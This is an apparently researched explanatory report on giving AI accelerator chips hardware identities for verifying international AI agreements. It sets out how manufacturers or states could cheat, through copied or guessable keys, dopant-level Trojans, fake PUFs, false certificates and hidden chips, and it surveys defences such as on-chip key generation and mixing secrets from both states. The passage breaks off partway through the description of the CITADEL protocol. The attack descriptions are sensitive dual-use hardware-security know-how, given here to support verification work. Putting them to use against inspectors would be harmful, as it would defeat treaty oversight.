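# Trusting the Foundry That Gives AI Chips Their Identities Under an International Agreement

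## How does an AI chip get an identity, and who has to be trusted?

A hardware identity is a secret number inside a chip that lets the chip prove over a network which individual device it is. Companies that sell AI accelerators, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models, already build such identities into some products, mainly so that cloud customers can check that a rented device is genuine. An international agreement to limit AI could also use these identities. Each state would declare its AI chips, and an inspecting side (a rival state or an international body) would check from time to time that those chips still respond and still run permitted software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six possible layers of verification, one of which is security features inside the chip. The others rely on external monitoring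 devices, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

Suppose an inspector sends a random number to a rack of accelerators in the inspected state and receives a valid signature. The signature proves only that whatever produced it had access to a particular secret key. The inspector also needs to know that a genuine chip from the declared list produced it and that nothing else could have. Whether the signature establishes this depends on what happened months or years earlier in a design office, a factory and a test hall, and on the honesty of the people who were there.

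### Keys, signatures and certificates

Public-key cryptography uses a private key and a matching public key. In the elliptic-curve version that current accelerators use, the private key is a large random number d. The public key is a point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of a fixed, published point G under the curve's rule for addition. Computing Q from d is fast, but no practical method is known for recovering d from Q. The holder of d signs a message by combining d with the message in a calculation, and anyone with Q can check the result. A signature is valid only for the message it signs, so the inspector's challenge contains a fresh random number, called a nonce, to prevent an operator from reusing a recorded answer.

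A public key does not show which device holds it. A certificate authority ties the key to a device by signing a certificate, a short file that lists the key and describes its holder. The authority may have its own certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root, whose key the checker has to accept without further proof. A registry collects the certificates or keys of genuine chips and marks those that have been revoked.

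Electronic passports and identity cards work in much the same way. *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (Reaz and Wunder, 2025) explains that the document's chip keeps a private key in protected memory, and that a signing authority of the issuing country is the root of the hierarchy. A border officer can usually let a foreign government vouch for its own citizens, but an arms inspector has to be more careful, because the government vouching for the chips may have something to hide.

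The root of trust inside the accelerator holds the private key and checks the first software to run when the power comes on. It also makes attestation possible, in which the chip returns a signed report containing the nonce, its identity and a set of measurements. A measurement is a hash of a piece of software or a setting, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the original changes. The signature protects the report from alteration on its way to the inspector, but it doesn't protect against a root of trust whose builders made it report false measurements.

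### From a design to a declared chip

An accelerator starts as code that a design team writes in a hardware language to describe the circuit. Software turns that code into a list of gates and wires and then into a layout, the drawing of every layer of the chip. Few teams write everything themselves. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots, describes how designers license expensive blocks such as memory controllers from other firms, rent design software from a handful of suppliers and take the basic building cells from the foundry. The designers could change almost anything, including the circuit that will later create or hold the key. They don't know any chip's key at this stage, because no chip exists yet. Once the chip is finished, they normally still control what firmware it will accept, because the firmware needs their signature.

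**Mask making** comes next. A mask shop, which may belong to the foundry or to a separate company, turns the layout into photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer. Its staff see the layout and could alter it. They cannot give each chip its own identity, though, because one set of masks prints every copy alike. Start-up code or a designer's public key in read-only memory is therefore the same across the whole production run, and a unique key has to come from somewhere else.

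The foundry then builds the chips on wafers, silicon discs that each carry dozens of large accelerators. The process takes months, and Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers. Foundry staff hold the masks, the process recipes and the wafers, and they could add circuitry that the designers never drew. The chips usually still have no key to steal. Manufacturing does create the small irregularities from which a PUF (a physical unclonable function, explained below) will derive its value, but nobody in the fab chooses them.

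The first electrical test happens while the chips are still on the wafer. A machine lowers fine needles onto each chip's contacts, applies power and runs test patterns. To find manufacturing faults, engineers need circuits that can read and set the chip's internal storage cells, and the same access may expose a key if one is already present. The machine can also write permanent data by blowing fuses, tiny on-chip elements that can't be restored once blown. Whoever controls the machine, its program and its logs could learn any secret that passes through it. That may be the foundry, the designer or a contractor.

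**Packaging** means cutting the wafer and mounting each working chip on a base with its connections. In NVIDIA's H100, the processor and its memory share one package. The packaging firm handles bare chips and could set aside, swap or examine some of them before sealing the package. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties that may gain access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

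At final test, the test house runs the packaged chip at working speed and temperature, assigns it a product grade, sets the remaining fuses and, on a well-run line, shuts off test access. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the H100 measures certain security fuses when it starts and derives its attestation key from the measurements. A test house that left those fuses in the wrong state would therefore affect every report the chip later signs.

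**Enrollment** can happen at either test or at a later station. Equipment reads out the chip's public key, a certificate authority signs a certificate for it, and the certificate goes into the registry. The staff at this station don't need to learn any private keys, but they control which public keys are accepted as belonging to chips. The authority's signature looks the same whether or not the key belongs to a chip.

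The chip then spends years in a data centre, in the physical possession of an operator who can disconnect it, move it or attack it. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how a challenge works on that model. The checking software generates a nonce of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU, which returns a report containing the nonce, signed with an attestation key. The chip generates this key afresh at each full reset, by a deterministic calculation, and signs the key's certificate with its permanent identity key. The checking software follows the certificates to the root, looks for revocations and compares the report's measurements with reference values for the same driver and model.

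Gu and colleagues count five certificates in the chain. From the bottom up, they cover the attestation key, the device identity, the provisioner (the authority that certifies individual devices), the model and the root. The attestation report carries 64 measurement records. To guard against a hostile data centre, NVIDIA has the checker discard the root certificate that the machine supplies and use its own stored copy, so that a corrupted driver cannot introduce a false root. But NVIDIA also runs the services that list revoked certificates and supply the reference values. Two rival governments would have to decide whether a company based in one of their countries could keep those roles.

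### Four parties behind one word

"Trusting the foundry" often means trusting four parties: the chip's designer, the foundry, the packaging and test house, and the certificate authority. The foundry is responsible only for making the circuit on the wafer match the layout it received, so an honest foundry will reproduce any flaw the designer put in that layout. The packaging and test house may know little about the design but still see keys pass through its equipment. The certificate authority could undermine the system without handling a chip, by adding a few false entries to the registry.

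One company may fill several of these roles. Flashbots gives the example of Intel, which designs and manufactures the processors that carry its SGX and TDX security features and runs the attestation service for them. NVIDIA designs and certifies its accelerators, but TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the wafers and does much of the advanced packaging.

Certification can also happen inside the factory. For its network switch trays, NVIDIA documents a root authority, an intermediate authority at company headquarters and, below that, a provisioning authority at each manufacturing facility that certifies devices directly. The H100's certificate chain also has a provisioner certificate immediately above the device's own, so the accelerators may well be certified in a similar way. If so, a company can guard its root key closely on its own premises and still depend on equipment at a production site to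 certify which devices are genuine.

### Where the secret number comes from

The oldest and simplest way to give a chip its private key is **key injection**. A machine outside the chip generates the key and writes it in during manufacture, usually by blowing fuses. Whoever runs the machine can keep a copy, even if the key is random and well protected inside the chip. Flashbots rejects the method for its own purposes for this reason, and cites the provisioning secret in Intel's SGX as an example of an injected key.

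A chip can also make its own key with a **random number generator**, a circuit that turns electrical noise into unpredictable bits. The chip stores the key permanently and releases only the public key. Flashbots sketch a version in which only the generator can write to the storage and there is no other way to read the generator's output. Fuses are again the usual storage; Apple uses them for the Secure Enclave, the security processor in its devices. But a blown fuse is relatively large, which makes it hard to protect from an attacker who has the chip in hand. Newer kinds of memory may hide the bits better, but researchers have studied their security less.

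A **PUF** (physical unclonable function) lets a chip regenerate its key from small manufacturing variations instead of storing it. *Public-Key Based Authentication Architecture for IoT Devices Using PUF* (Akhundov, van der Sluis and colleagues, 2020) explains the type that uses SRAM, the fast memory found on most chips. Each SRAM cell contains two inverters that are designed to match, but manufacturing never makes them exactly equal. When the chip powers on, each cell therefore tends to settle at a particular value, 0 or 1, and an array of cells produces a pattern unique to that chip. The pattern varies slightly from one start to the next, so the chip uses helper data, extra information from enrollment, to correct the errors and recover the same key each time. In the paper's design, a 256-bit key needs 752 bytes of helper data. Someone with the complete layout files still could not predict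 the key, because the differences between the inverters do not appear in the layout.

In their enrollment procedure, the chip derives its private key x and the helper data, computes the public key from x, and sends out its identification number, the helper data and the public key. A trusted third party signs those three items and files the certificate. The private key never leaves the chip. But the procedure takes place "in a secure environment" and needs a third party whom everyone trusts, and both are hard to find in an agreement between rivals.

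If a key is injected into the chip, whoever operates the injection equipment can keep a copy without attacking anything. An on-chip generator or a PUF removes this easy way to get a copy, but only if the manufactured chip contains the circuit in the design and no test path leads to the secret.

### What current accelerators do

Nertney, writing for NVIDIA, gives the clearest public account of the process. NVIDIA burns a different private identity key into fuses in each H100 and keeps the public key, and "all copies of these private keys are destroyed during the manufacturing process." Nertney does not name the method, but the wording suggests key injection, since a key that had never existed outside the chip would leave no copies to destroy. This assurance is probably enough for a bank that rents GPUs, but an inspector from a rival state has no way to confirm that the copies were destroyed.

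Outside researchers have been able to add only some of the missing detail. Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced their description together from patents, a presentation, NVIDIA's open-source driver and their own experiments. NVIDIA's patents indicate that only one security processor on the GPU can reach the identity key and that this processor produces the attestation report, but according to the presentation, a different processor produces it. The researchers could not determine which is correct. They consider the discrepancy harmless for users, who must trust the part of the chip containing both processors anyway. However, an inspecting side that planned to examine the circuit would want to know which processor to look for.

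Related products follow the same broad pattern. Production staff store a device certificate in write-protected memory on the BlueField-3, a network processor, and the chip generates further certificates each time it boots, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. NVIDIA also runs a public web service for the certificates that attestation needs, which is in effect a working, vendor-controlled registry. Baker and colleagues list Huawei, Google and Graphcore among the other designers that have built or announced comparable security features for AI chips.

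### A state that acts with its companies

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security, a Prover, who wants to show compliance, and a Verifier, who checks it. In an agreement between governments, these are the inspected state and the inspecting side. Unusually, the inspecting side has to allow for a designer, a manufacturer, a cloud provider and a user all working together against it, because a government can coordinate the companies under its authority.

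In most security problems, some of these parties check on the others. A customer who distrusts a cloud company relies on the chip vendor, and a designer who distrusts a foundry can compare finished chips with its own drawings. The inspecting side has no such ally under an international agreement, so it has to establish for itself things that others take on trust, such as that a chip's layout matches its design code or that its performance counters are accurate. Research on malicious hardware often suspects the manufacturer but assumes the designer is honest. Baker and colleagues suspect the designer as well, which raises the question of who generates the keys and who may sign new firmware. Several of the security experts they interviewed said they do not normally plan for this kind of threat. An agreement does have some advantages, chiefly that it can provide for on-site inspections, which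 few commercial customers could demand.

How far collusion could extend depends on where the companies are, so the same certificate may be good evidence for one party and worth very little to the other. If Chinese inspectors challenged an NVIDIA accelerator in Texas, the designer and the certificate authority would both be in the inspected state, though the wafer might have come from Taiwan. If American inspectors challenged the same model in Shanghai, those two companies would be in the inspectors' own country, and the Chinese government would be the one to worry about hidden functions. If American inspectors challenged an accelerator that Huawei designed and a Chinese fab made, almost the whole supply chain could be in the inspected state.

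Commercial security does not try to cover this case. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) covers hardware that hides data from a machine's operator, which is the main reason accelerators now carry identity keys. It generally treats attacks during chip manufacturing, and during key injection or generation, as out of scope. Cruder supply-chain changes, such as an added debugging port, remain in scope. The stated goal is to make attacks by the owner or operator economically or logically unviable, and the consortium concedes that nation states may weigh those costs differently. NVIDIA likewise treats sophisticated physical attacks on the H100 as out of scope.

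Stopping there makes sense for the market these products serve. The likely attacker is a dishonest administrator or another tenant of the same cloud. The vendor's income depends on its reputation, and a customer who believed the vendor was hostile would be unlikely to buy the chip. Cost is another reason. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) considers protection against tampering in the chip maker's supply chain less likely than other improvements because it would require new designs. Government users with more to lose already get different advice. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, tells those who handle highly sensitive data to consider the security of the entire hardware and software supply chain.

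*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms against commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries, and finds that the ones treaty verification most needs are also the least mature. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be impossible to tamper with, so long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, much as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. That standard seems reasonable for enclosures and circuits, but it suits keys badly. An examiner with a good enough microscope has some hope of finding a malicious circuit. But as Flashbots point out, a chip whose private key someone copied at the factory can be physically identical to one whose key nobody else has.

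## What could a dishonest manufacturer do when identities are created?

The easiest fraud for a manufacturer that injects keys is to keep a copy of each one. If the copies reach the inspected state, an ordinary server there can impersonate the chips. For an accelerator like the H100, the server can create its own attestation key, certify it with the copied identity key, and sign a report containing whatever measurements the inspecting side expects. The real accelerators could be training a banned model at a secret site while the inspecting side believes that every declared chip is in its place and running permitted software.

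A location check might not expose the fraud. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a proposal to time a chip's replies to trusted servers, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. But the timing only locates whatever holds the key, so a server with copied keys in the declared data centre would pass.

Nothing in a chip shows that a copy of its private key exists, and one well-documented case of keys made outside the chip was discovered only because of a mistake. Estonia's identity cards contain private keys, and the state's contract with the manufacturer, Gemalto, required each card's chip to generate its own. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) analysed certificates from the public repository and found that Gemalto had generated some keys outside the chip. In several cases it had carelessly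 put the same private key on different people's cards, so the holders could impersonate each other. The newspaper Postimees reported in *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* that later analysis put the number of cards with keys generated outside the chip at 74,581. Gemalto probably did this to save time, since a chip can take minutes to generate a key. The company denied any breach.

Estonia's own police and border guard owned the machines but did not know what the machines were doing. Confirming the problem took nearly 18 months, and one investigator told Postimees that it might never be possible to find out whether anyone had stolen keys. Airika Harrik reported for the Estonian science site Novaator that security audits had missed the practice for five years.

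A manufacturer that intended to cheat would leave fewer clues, because it would give every chip a different key to avoid duplicates. The Estonian investigators also looked for statistical patterns, because software that generates RSA keys (an older type than elliptic-curve keys) often leaves traces in the numbers it chooses. Elliptic-curve keys carry far fewer traces. If the private key d is uniformly random, the public key Q does not reveal which machine chose d. Creating the key inside the chip can limit the risk of copying, but this protection depends on the chip's source of randomness.

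### Keys that are easy to guess

A 128-bit random number has 2^128 possible values, far too many for anyone to try. If only 32 of those bits are unpredictable, 2^32 candidates remain, or about 4.3 billion. A computer testing a million per second would finish in about 72 minutes. If a chip derived its private key from such a number, an attacker could calculate the public key for each candidate until one matched the registry. This would have the same effect as copying the private key.

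Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed how a foundry could weaken a generator this much without adding any transistors or wires. Doping adds traces of other elements to silicon, which determines how each part of a transistor conducts. The researchers changed the doping of a few transistors so that some of the generator's storage cells always gave the same value, but left the wiring and the shapes of the transistors unchanged.

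One attack alters a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The design's last stage produces a number r = AES_K(c) by encrypting a 128-bit value c under a 128-bit key K with AES, a standard encryption algorithm. Normally both c and K are random. In the altered design, K is constant, and so are all but n bits of c, where the attacker chooses n. Someone who knows the constants has to consider only 2^n possible values of r. To everyone else the output looks random, because AES gives very different results even for inputs that differ in a few bits.

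With n set to 32, the altered design passed every test in the suite that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes for random numbers. It also passed the generator's built-in self-test, which runs at each start. That test feeds in known data and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. The attacker can use simulation to find constants that give the right checksum. Intel had left out the usual test ports because they could expose secrets, so an outside tester would have had no other functional test to run. The self-test still detected ordinary manufacturing defects, which would have made the altered chips look more normal.

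The altered doping is a physical trace, but it is hard to see. Becker and colleagues considered it impractical to find in a large modern chip, but later work showed that a scanning electron microscope can reveal it.

Duplicate keys in the registry may be another trace of the attack. A million chips form about 500 billion pairs, so if there are only 4.3 billion possible keys, about 116 pairs should share a key. ERR News' *Rebuttal*, an Estonian official's defence of the country's cards, mentions a case of accidental duplicates in Taiwan, where 104 of 2 million identity cards had identical keys. A more careful attacker would leave 48 bits unpredictable. A million chips would then probably contain no duplicates, and a search at a billion candidates per second would still take little more than three days.

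In the conference talk on their paper, Becker and colleagues said that nobody had yet found a real hardware Trojan and that all the examples came from universities. They also thought that an attacker's main difficulty would be to reverse-engineer the design and learn how the manufacturer tests it. A foundry would face that difficulty unless its government could also get the designer's help.

In their second experiment, the researchers altered two gates in a circuit that performs part of AES. The circuit's outputs all remained correct, but its power consumption now depended on the secret key. In simulation, someone who knew about the change could recover the key from power measurements, while common power-analysis attacks worked no better than before. A comparable change to an accelerator's signing circuit would let an operator extract identity keys in its own data centre long after enrollment,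 even if nobody did anything wrong during enrollment.

Weak keys can also come from a mistake. In 2017 Czech researchers found that the Infineon chips in Estonia's identity cards chose RSA keys from too small a range. Breaking one 2048-bit key would take about 140 years of processor time, or roughly $1,000 of electricity, according to the researchers' figures in Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*. The flaw affected a whole type of chip, and in Spain alone it may have reached more than 17 million identity cards, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's former president, said that Infineon had discovered the flaw in February but that neither Infineon nor Gemalto had told Estonia, which learned of it from the researchers in late August. A manufacturer may therefore know for months that it can break its customers' keys. If the weakness comes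 out, the manufacturer can call it a mistake, and a deliberate weakness may look much the same as an accidental one.

### A function in place of a PUF

A PUF derives its key from manufacturing variations that nobody chooses, which seems to avoid both problems, but the user of a finished chip has to trust that the circuit is a PUF. *PUFs in Security Protocols* (Rührmair and van Dijk, 2013) describes a card issuer who replaces the PUF with a pseudorandom function g, a calculation whose results look random to anyone without its secret seed s. When the card receives an input c, it returns g_s(c). The issuer knows g and s, so it can compute the same answer without the card. If the function is cryptographically strong, no practical series of inputs and outputs will reveal the substitution.

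For an accelerator, the manufacturer could derive each chip's key from its serial number and a single seed used for all the chips. It could then know every key in the registry by storing only the seed, whereas with injected keys it would have to store each one. The inspecting side would believe that the keys came from uncontrolled physical variation.

The substitution leaves a trace in the silicon, because the chip needs a circuit to calculate the function. An examiner has to open the chip to look for that circuit, which destroys the chip even if it is genuine, and Rührmair and van Dijk expect that cheats would learn to disguise the circuit. Finding a real PUF would not rule out cheating either. Abecasis, Mateus and Vlachou (2025), in *Universally Composable Commitments with Communicating Malicious Physically Uncloneable Functions*, review earlier work on devices that wrap a malicious circuit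 around a genuine PUF. An honest user cannot distinguish such a device from a genuine PUF without the added circuit.

Rührmair and van Dijk worked out attacks on protocols more elaborate than key storage and simple identification, which they consider less affected. That view is reasonable for a bank that issues its own cards and has no motive to fake their PUFs, but an inspecting side may be relying on a PUF that its rival made.

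Researchers have also made some progress in physical copying. *Clones of the Unclonable* (2022) reports practical duplicates of optical PUFs, which scatter light, and warns that a malicious manufacturer could use such duplicates to cheat unnoticed. The experiment did not test the SRAM PUFs found in processors.

### False entries and missing chips

A certificate authority can certify a key pair that someone generated on a laptop. Software holding the private key can then respond to every challenge, and the inspecting side would believe in chips that do not exist. It could find out by visiting the data centre and asking to see the chips, or by comparing the number of registry entries with the number of chips the factory made. Flashbots count phony certificates, along with copied keys, among the most obvious weaknesses in today's arrangements.

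A dishonest manufacturer could leave real chips out of the registry, giving the inspected state computing power that nobody is watching. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes overproduction, in which a foundry secretly makes extra chips to the same specifications as the originals. A foundry can also lie about its yield, the share of chips that work. *COMA* (Azar, Farahmand and colleagues, 2019) raises this problem for chips that stay locked until the designer activates them, because a foundry that exaggerates its failures can ask for more identities than it needs. The same lie would help to evade a registry. If a production run has room for 60,000 chips and 80% of them work, a foundry that reports 70% enrolls 42,000 chips and keeps 6,000 working ones that its records list as scrap.

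False entries can hide missing chips. A state that received 100,000 accelerators could enroll 90,000 and have a friendly certificate authority add 10,000 false certificates. The registry would then have 100,000 entries, matching the number of chips delivered, and every entry would respond when challenged. Comparing totals would not reveal the missing chips, so inspectors would have to match individual entries to physical chips.

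Hiding large numbers of chips is difficult. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that an evader would need large-scale smuggling or fabrication. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), secret fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, which leaves diversion from a known fab as the more likely route. The paper proposes tracking every chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. Ansari compares a chip registry to the accounting that nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium. The comparison works well here because inspectors could compare the number of wafers started with the numbers of chips packaged and destroyed. An unenrolled chip has no physical defect that would reveal it, but finding even one in use would be strong evidence of a violation.

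A few thousand missing chips may make little difference to a limit on the very largest training runs, but they matter more for rules on research, because running existing models takes relatively few chips. For that reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that one chip-based check would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

### Dishonest firmware with a valid signature

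A dishonest designer could use its authority over firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, to sign a version that reports permitted work while the chip trains a banned model. The inspecting side would receive a false report even though the chip was genuine, its key was secret and its certificate was correct.

Measurements should catch altered firmware, since it has a different hash. They fail if the designer also supplies the list of approved hashes, as NVIDIA does for its own GPUs, or if the dishonest code runs early enough to control what the chip measures. The designer can also supply altered firmware years after a flawless chip leaves the factory, and the chip can return to the normal version before an inspection. This leaves no mark on the silicon, but if inspectors obtained a copy of the firmware, anyone could check whose key had signed it.

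### How many chips, and what mark

Flashbots points out that an examiner can find chips containing a Trojan by comparing chips with one another, but not if all of them contain the same Trojan. That is quite likely, because a foundry that wanted to alter only some chips would need a second set of masks and would have to keep the wafers separate. Alterations to the circuit therefore tend to affect whole production runs, whereas a manufacturer can copy keys and falsify records for as few chips as it likes.

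| Failure | Chips affected | Mark in the silicon | Other possible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied key | Any number | None | Logs of the injection machine; duplicate keys after a mistake |
| Weakened generator | Usually a whole run | Altered circuit or doping | Duplicate keys, if the weakness is severe |
| Substituted PUF | Usually a whole run | Extra or replaced circuit | Stored copies of the seed |
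| False certificate | Any number of entries | No chip to examine | Mismatch with production totals; nothing to see on a visit |
| Chip never enrolled | Any number | None | Production and scrap records; discovery of the chip |
| Misused firmware signature | One chip or every chip of a model | None | The signed file; unexpected measurements |

Destroying and photographing sample chips can help only with the two failures that alter the circuit. The other four require evidence about people, machines and records, much of which must be collected during production.

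### When the manufacturer favours the inspecting side

Several of these methods work equally well against the inspected state, for example to spy on it. An impostor who had a copy of the identity key and could intercept a user's connection could pose as the chip and read the data meant for it, which might include the state's most valuable models. Dishonest firmware could read the same data from inside the chip.

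A dishonest manufacturer could also sabotage a chip with firmware that shuts it down or slows it. Becker and colleagues describe earlier work by others in which altered doping made circuits wear out early, although the attacker could not predict exactly when they would fail.

Some protections for one side create dangers for the other. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the inspecting side does not trust the vendor, it may be possible to revoke the vendor's approval key and let the inspecting side approve firmware. This would stop the inspected state's designer from signing dishonest firmware, but it would also allow the inspectors to sign dishonest firmware themselves. For chips that block prohibited work, Baker and colleagues acknowledge the risk of adversarial use and point to proposals that would require several parties to approve any enforcement.

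Export policy already raises the worry that chips could contain hidden functions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites NVIDIA's technology for verifying where its chips are and the Chip Security Act, which a committee of the US House of Representatives passed in March 2026. American officials can see such features as a defence against smuggling, but a foreign government may wonder what else the chips report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that new chips with better security would take at least two years to develop, partly because both sides would need to trust that nobody had built in a backdoor.

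Copied keys could also be used to forge evidence. The inspecting side chooses the nonce, so if it had a copy of the chip's key, it could write both the challenge and the reply and produce a signed report of a banned training run that never happened. The accused state could not disprove the report from the signature alone. A state that had broken the agreement could use the same doubt to dismiss a true report as a forgery.

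## Can a key be created so that the foundry never learns it?

If a chip generates its own key, the foundry never has to learn it, as long as the key-generating circuit has no backdoor. Convincing a certificate authority that a public key came from a real chip is harder, because the people running the equipment may be lying.

### Generating the key on the chip

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, has unusually detailed public instructions for this step. Its *Device Provisioning* assumes that neither the wafer foundry nor the packaging and test house can keep a secret. Apart from the chip, the only equipment on the factory floor trusted with secrets is a server attached to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that holds keys.

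The tester unlocks the chip and loads set-up software, whose signature the chip checks with a public key in its read-only memory. The chip then generates its secrets from its own source of randomness, stores them and locks the relevant fuses. It sends out its public key and device number with a tag, a short code that only a holder of a particular shared key can compute. The server recomputes the tag and, if the two match, signs a certificate and returns it to the chip. No private key passes through the factory's equipment.

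The tag is meant to prevent false certificates, since a public key made on a laptop would arrive without a valid tag. But the chip and the server must already share the tag key, and OpenTitan does not publish the method that gives it to them. OpenTitan also assumes that the foundry and the packaging house do not collude to attack this method, although it considers some mitigations. A government that controls both companies could make them collude.

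OpenTitan also supports injection, in which a server generates the secrets and encrypts them for a particular chip, so the test equipment handles only encrypted data. This protects the secrets from the test house but not from whoever controls the server.

Caliptra, another open-source root of trust, is intended for data-centre chips, including accelerators. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contribute to its specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024; revised July 2025). The block occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre, a negligible area on a large accelerator. Its identity key comes from a 512-bit factory secret, which either the chip's own random number generator or an outside HSM can supply. To generate the secret on the chip, the tester sets a request bit through the test port. The start-up code confirms that the chip is in its manufacturing state, reads 512 random bits and passes them to the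 fuse controller. The tester then runs the step that burns them into the fuses.

CHIPS Alliance warns that someone between the chip and the certificate authority could replace the chip's certificate request with their own. To prevent this, its *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* has the chip attach an authentication code to the request, and an HSM checks the code before endorsing the key. As with OpenTitan's tag, an insider who knew the secret used to compute the code could bypass the check.

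### Waiting until the chip has left the factory

A chip could also generate its key only after it reaches its operator or an inspection site. Flashbots argues that people who handled the chip before then would be less of a threat, because there would have been no key for them to take.

Delaying only the certificate achieves less. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes a vendor that builds chips for one buyer. The vendor installs the secret and collects each chip's certificate request at the factory, but ships the chip without a certificate. The buyer endorses the request when the chip arrives, and so controls which chips count as genuine, but a copy of the secret made at the factory still works.

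If the key is created only after the chip leaves the foundry, the chip has no secret to identify it in transit, and someone could swap it for another. A public serial number helps a little. The identifier in OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* has room for the wafer lot and the chip's position on the wafer, which inspectors could compare with production records. Anyone can copy a serial number, though, so the shipment would also need seals or an escort.

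Where the chip generates its key also matters. If the chips go straight to the inspected state's data centre, the state's staff control the connection to the registry and could enroll keys from a laptop. Late enrollment would therefore have to happen where inspectors can see each chip and attach their own equipment to it.

### Mixing in values from both states

Neither state has to rely entirely on the chip's random numbers if each contributes a number of its own:

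key = H(chip value, inspected state's value, inspecting side's value)

The three values are c, s and v, and the one-way function H turns them into a single number of fixed length. Someone who is missing even one of the values, and cannot guess it, cannot calculate the key.

The inspected state knows s, so it could impersonate the chip if it also learned c and v. At least one of those two must stay secret from that state and from any foundry working with it. The inspecting side knows v and could forge a report if it learned c and s, so at least one of those must stay secret from it. If c is truly random and never leaves the chip, both states could publish their values without harm. Their values matter when the foundry has copied c or made it easy to guess. Security against the inspected state then depends entirely on keeping v secret, and security against the inspecting side on keeping s secret.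 Each state should choose a new value for every chip and delete it after enrollment, because checking a signature requires only the public key.

Getting v into the chip secretly is difficult. The inspecting side could encrypt it for the chip, but the chip would need a private key to decrypt it, and the foundry may have a copy of that key. So inspectors would have to load v through equipment they control before the chip goes to the inspected state's data centre.

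A dishonest chip could ignore v and compute H(c, s, 0). The resulting public key would look as random as any other, and a foundry that knew c and s could calculate the private key. Nobody could check the calculation from outside without knowing c, which is supposed to be secret.

Elliptic-curve arithmetic can avoid this problem. Suppose the chip adds the values instead of hashing them, so that its private key is d = c + s + v. Before it receives s or v, it must publish the point C = cG, calculated like any public key. The two states publish S = sG and V = vG, which do not reveal s or v. The chip's public key must then be Q = C + S + V, and anyone can check that sum. A chip that left out v would not know the private key for Q and could not sign with it. The chip must publish C first because, if it knew s and v beforehand, it could choose c to produce a private key that the foundry already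 had.

Commercial designs already combine secrets from more than one party. OpenTitan starts with a root key from the chip's maker, then mixes in a second value from the maker and, later, one for the owner. It also mixes in measurements of the software, so changing the software can change the key. Caliptra has four 8-byte slots for "field entropy", random values that the owner can add after delivery. Two rival states could fill two slots each, contributing 128 bits apiece.

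CHIPS Alliance intends field entropy as a defence against someone who stole the factory secret before the chip reached its owner. Once the owner fills slots on the chip with new values, the chip derives a second identity that the thief cannot calculate. The owner must not rely on the factory identity alone when registering the second one, because the thief could use the stolen secret to vouch for a false replacement. Field entropy protects an owner from a dishonest maker, but under an agreement the owner is in the inspected state and may be working with the maker. The inspecting side would therefore have to fill some of the slots itself.

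### Two protocols for untrusted plants

COMA and CITADEL are academic designs for giving chips an identity in plants that the designer does not trust.

Azar and colleagues designed COMA for chips that stay locked until their owner activates them. Each chip has a trusted partner, which is either a second chip from a trusted fab in the same package or a remote server. The partners need a shared secret key, and a PUF in the untrusted chip supplies it. A simple method would open a readout path by blowing one set of fuses and close it by blowing another. The researchers rejected this because a foundry might open the path, copy the key and repair the fuses. COMA works as follows:

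1. The designer puts an enrollment authority's public key into the chip's layout or its one-time programmable memory.
2. In a secure facility, the authority sends the chip several inputs, called challenges. The PUF accepts a very large number of different challenges, so the foundry cannot record every response in advance.
3. The chip encrypts each response with the authority's public key before releasing it.
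4. The authority decrypts the responses and picks one of the challenges at random. The chip stores that challenge permanently, and the response to it becomes the secret key.
5. The authority records the key in the trusted partner.

Someone who records all the traffic sees only encrypted responses. But COMA's security still depends on the PUF being real and the encryption circuit leaking nothing. Azar and colleagues would treat a substituted PUF as a hardware Trojan and look for it by measuring power consumption. They also suggest checking whether similar challenges produce responses related in the way a real PUF's would be, but leave such tests to future work.

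The choice of PUF is another weakness. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) reports that PUFs accepting very many challenges have been attacked repeatedly, especially with machine learning, and that nobody has yet shown them to be secure. The simpler PUFs that produce a single key have a better security record and are already widely used commercially.

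COMA also leaves the authority knowing the chip's key. The same is true of SIM cards, which the IRTF, a research body for internet protocols, gives as a common example of identities based on shared secrets. Two rival states could not accept this, because whichever one ran the authority could forge the chip's replies. The public-key enrollment that Akhundov and colleagues describe avoids the problem because the chip exports only its public key.

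CITADEL, by Raj and colleagues, deals with the moment when a new chip first receives power in an untrusted test facility. The staff there could intercept the chip's identity and use it to register a counterfeit. CITADEL is a small security subsystem that manages PUFs spread across the chip's functional blocks. The chip sits physically inside an HSM throughout the procedure:

1. The chip starts up and connects through the HSM to an online registry.
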